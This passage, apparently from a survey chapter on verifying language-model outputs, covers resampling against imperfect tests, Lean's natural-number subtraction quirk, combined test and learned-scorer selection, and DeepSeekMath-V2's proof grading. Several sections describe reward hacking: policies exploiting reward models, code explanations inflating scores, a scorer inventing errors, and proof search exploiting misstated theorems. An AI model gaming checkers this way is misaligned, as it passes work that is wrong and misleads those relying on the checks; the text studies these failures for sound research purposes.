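$$\frac{r}{r + (1-s)(1-r)}.$$

More samples make it more likely that some program passes, but they do not change this probability.

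Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with $r = 0.87$, and 42% as hard, with $r = 0.13$. The tests catch 75% of wrong programs. The cap is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, or about 72% overall. The table follows from these figures. Its last column counts a correct program as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no program as 0.

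| Maximum number of samples | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.43 |
| no limit | 72% | 28% | 0.43 |

Easy tasks almost always pass on the first or second attempt, so later samples go mainly to hard tasks, where most programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two samples, even ignoring the computation used. Better tests help much more than further sampling. Tests that caught 95% of wrong programs would raise the cap to 89%.

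In the experiments, weaker models had lower caps because a larger share of their passing programs was wrong. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. These models are now old, but the argument holds for any policy and any checker that accepts some wrong solutions, provided the search returns the first program to pass. A method that compares several passing programs can exceed the cap.

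Stroebl and colleagues treat proof assistants as free of such errors. They are right about checking whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. The statement "some natural number $n$ satisfies $n - 1 = n$" is false in ordinary mathematics, yet Lean accepts a proof of it with $n = 0$. A search for any accepted proof will exploit a mismatch like this if that is the easiest way to find one, and training will then reward it.

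### Combining tests with a learned scorer

Tests and learned scorers make different mistakes, so combining them can be more reliable than using either alone. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *R2E-Gym* on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of the problems in one attempt and 64.4% in at least one of 26 attempts.

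They tried two ways to choose among the attempts. In one, another agent wrote ten new tests for each problem, and the system also ran the project's existing tests to find changes that broke something else. In the other, a trained model read the agent's entire record of work, including its reasoning, and estimated whether the result was correct.

| How the system chose | Problems solved |
|---|---|
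| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Tests only | 42–43% |
| Learned scorer only | 42–43% |
| Both, 16 attempts | 49.4% |
| Both, 26 attempts | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice, 26 attempts | 64.4% |

The tests alone or the learned scorer alone closed a little over a quarter of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among attempts, and combining them closed 55%. The tests often gave good and bad attempts the same result. The learned scorer separated them better, but the agent's explanations could raise its scores even when the code was wrong. Jain and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished attempts, so their agent had no chance to learn what earned high scores.

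In training, the way of combining two rewards matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, wanted shorter solutions. One existing method adds a bonus based on length to the reward for a correct answer. With it, the training reward kept rising while the policy lost its ability to reason, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.4%, compared with 78.2% for ordinary GRPO. Their own method trains a model to score conciseness and counts its score $c$ only when the answer is right:

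$$\text{reward} = R\,(1 + w\,c),$$

where $R$ is the checker's 0 or 1 and the weight $w$ varies with the problem's difficulty and the stage of training. A short wrong answer earns nothing. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 8.1% in relative terms, or about three points, and responses were 20% shorter. The policy can still exploit errors in the conciseness score, but only among responses with correct final answers.

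### Proofs that no program can mark

A proof in ordinary language has no final answer to match and no formal statement to check, so a learned scorer has to supply the whole reward. DeepSeek abandoned process reward models in the R1 project partly because policies exploited them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company later trained a policy on a model's judgment of complete proofs.

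The first version of this scorer learned from proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. It wrote an analysis of each proof, gave a grade, and earned more reward the closer its grade was to the experts'. It could exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while describing errors that did not exist. The team therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the grade, and multiplied its score into the first model's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the grades. These quality scores came from the second model, so part of the gain may come from the scorer learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

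Training then alternated between policy and scorer. As the policy wrote proofs whose flaws were harder to find, those proofs became training data for the next scorer. The system analyzed each proof many times and used the second kind of judgment to confirm reported errors. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The scorer can adapt to the policy this way, as a critic does when its training continues, but it has no checker's verdicts to correct it.

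Repeated analysis makes errors much easier to catch if the analyses fail independently. If each analysis has a 5% chance of detecting a particular flaw, at least one of 64 will detect it 96% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of reporting an error in a correct proof, that proof will pass all 64 only 4% of the time, so false alarms have to be very rare. Repetition also does not help with a flaw that every analysis misses.

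For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and analyzed each 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones in response to the reported errors, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. The results are the best evidence that the policy had not merely learned to satisfy its scorer, because human experts graded them. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, while on the others the model typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. Their comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because it used the team's own scorer, which their policy had been trained to satisfy.
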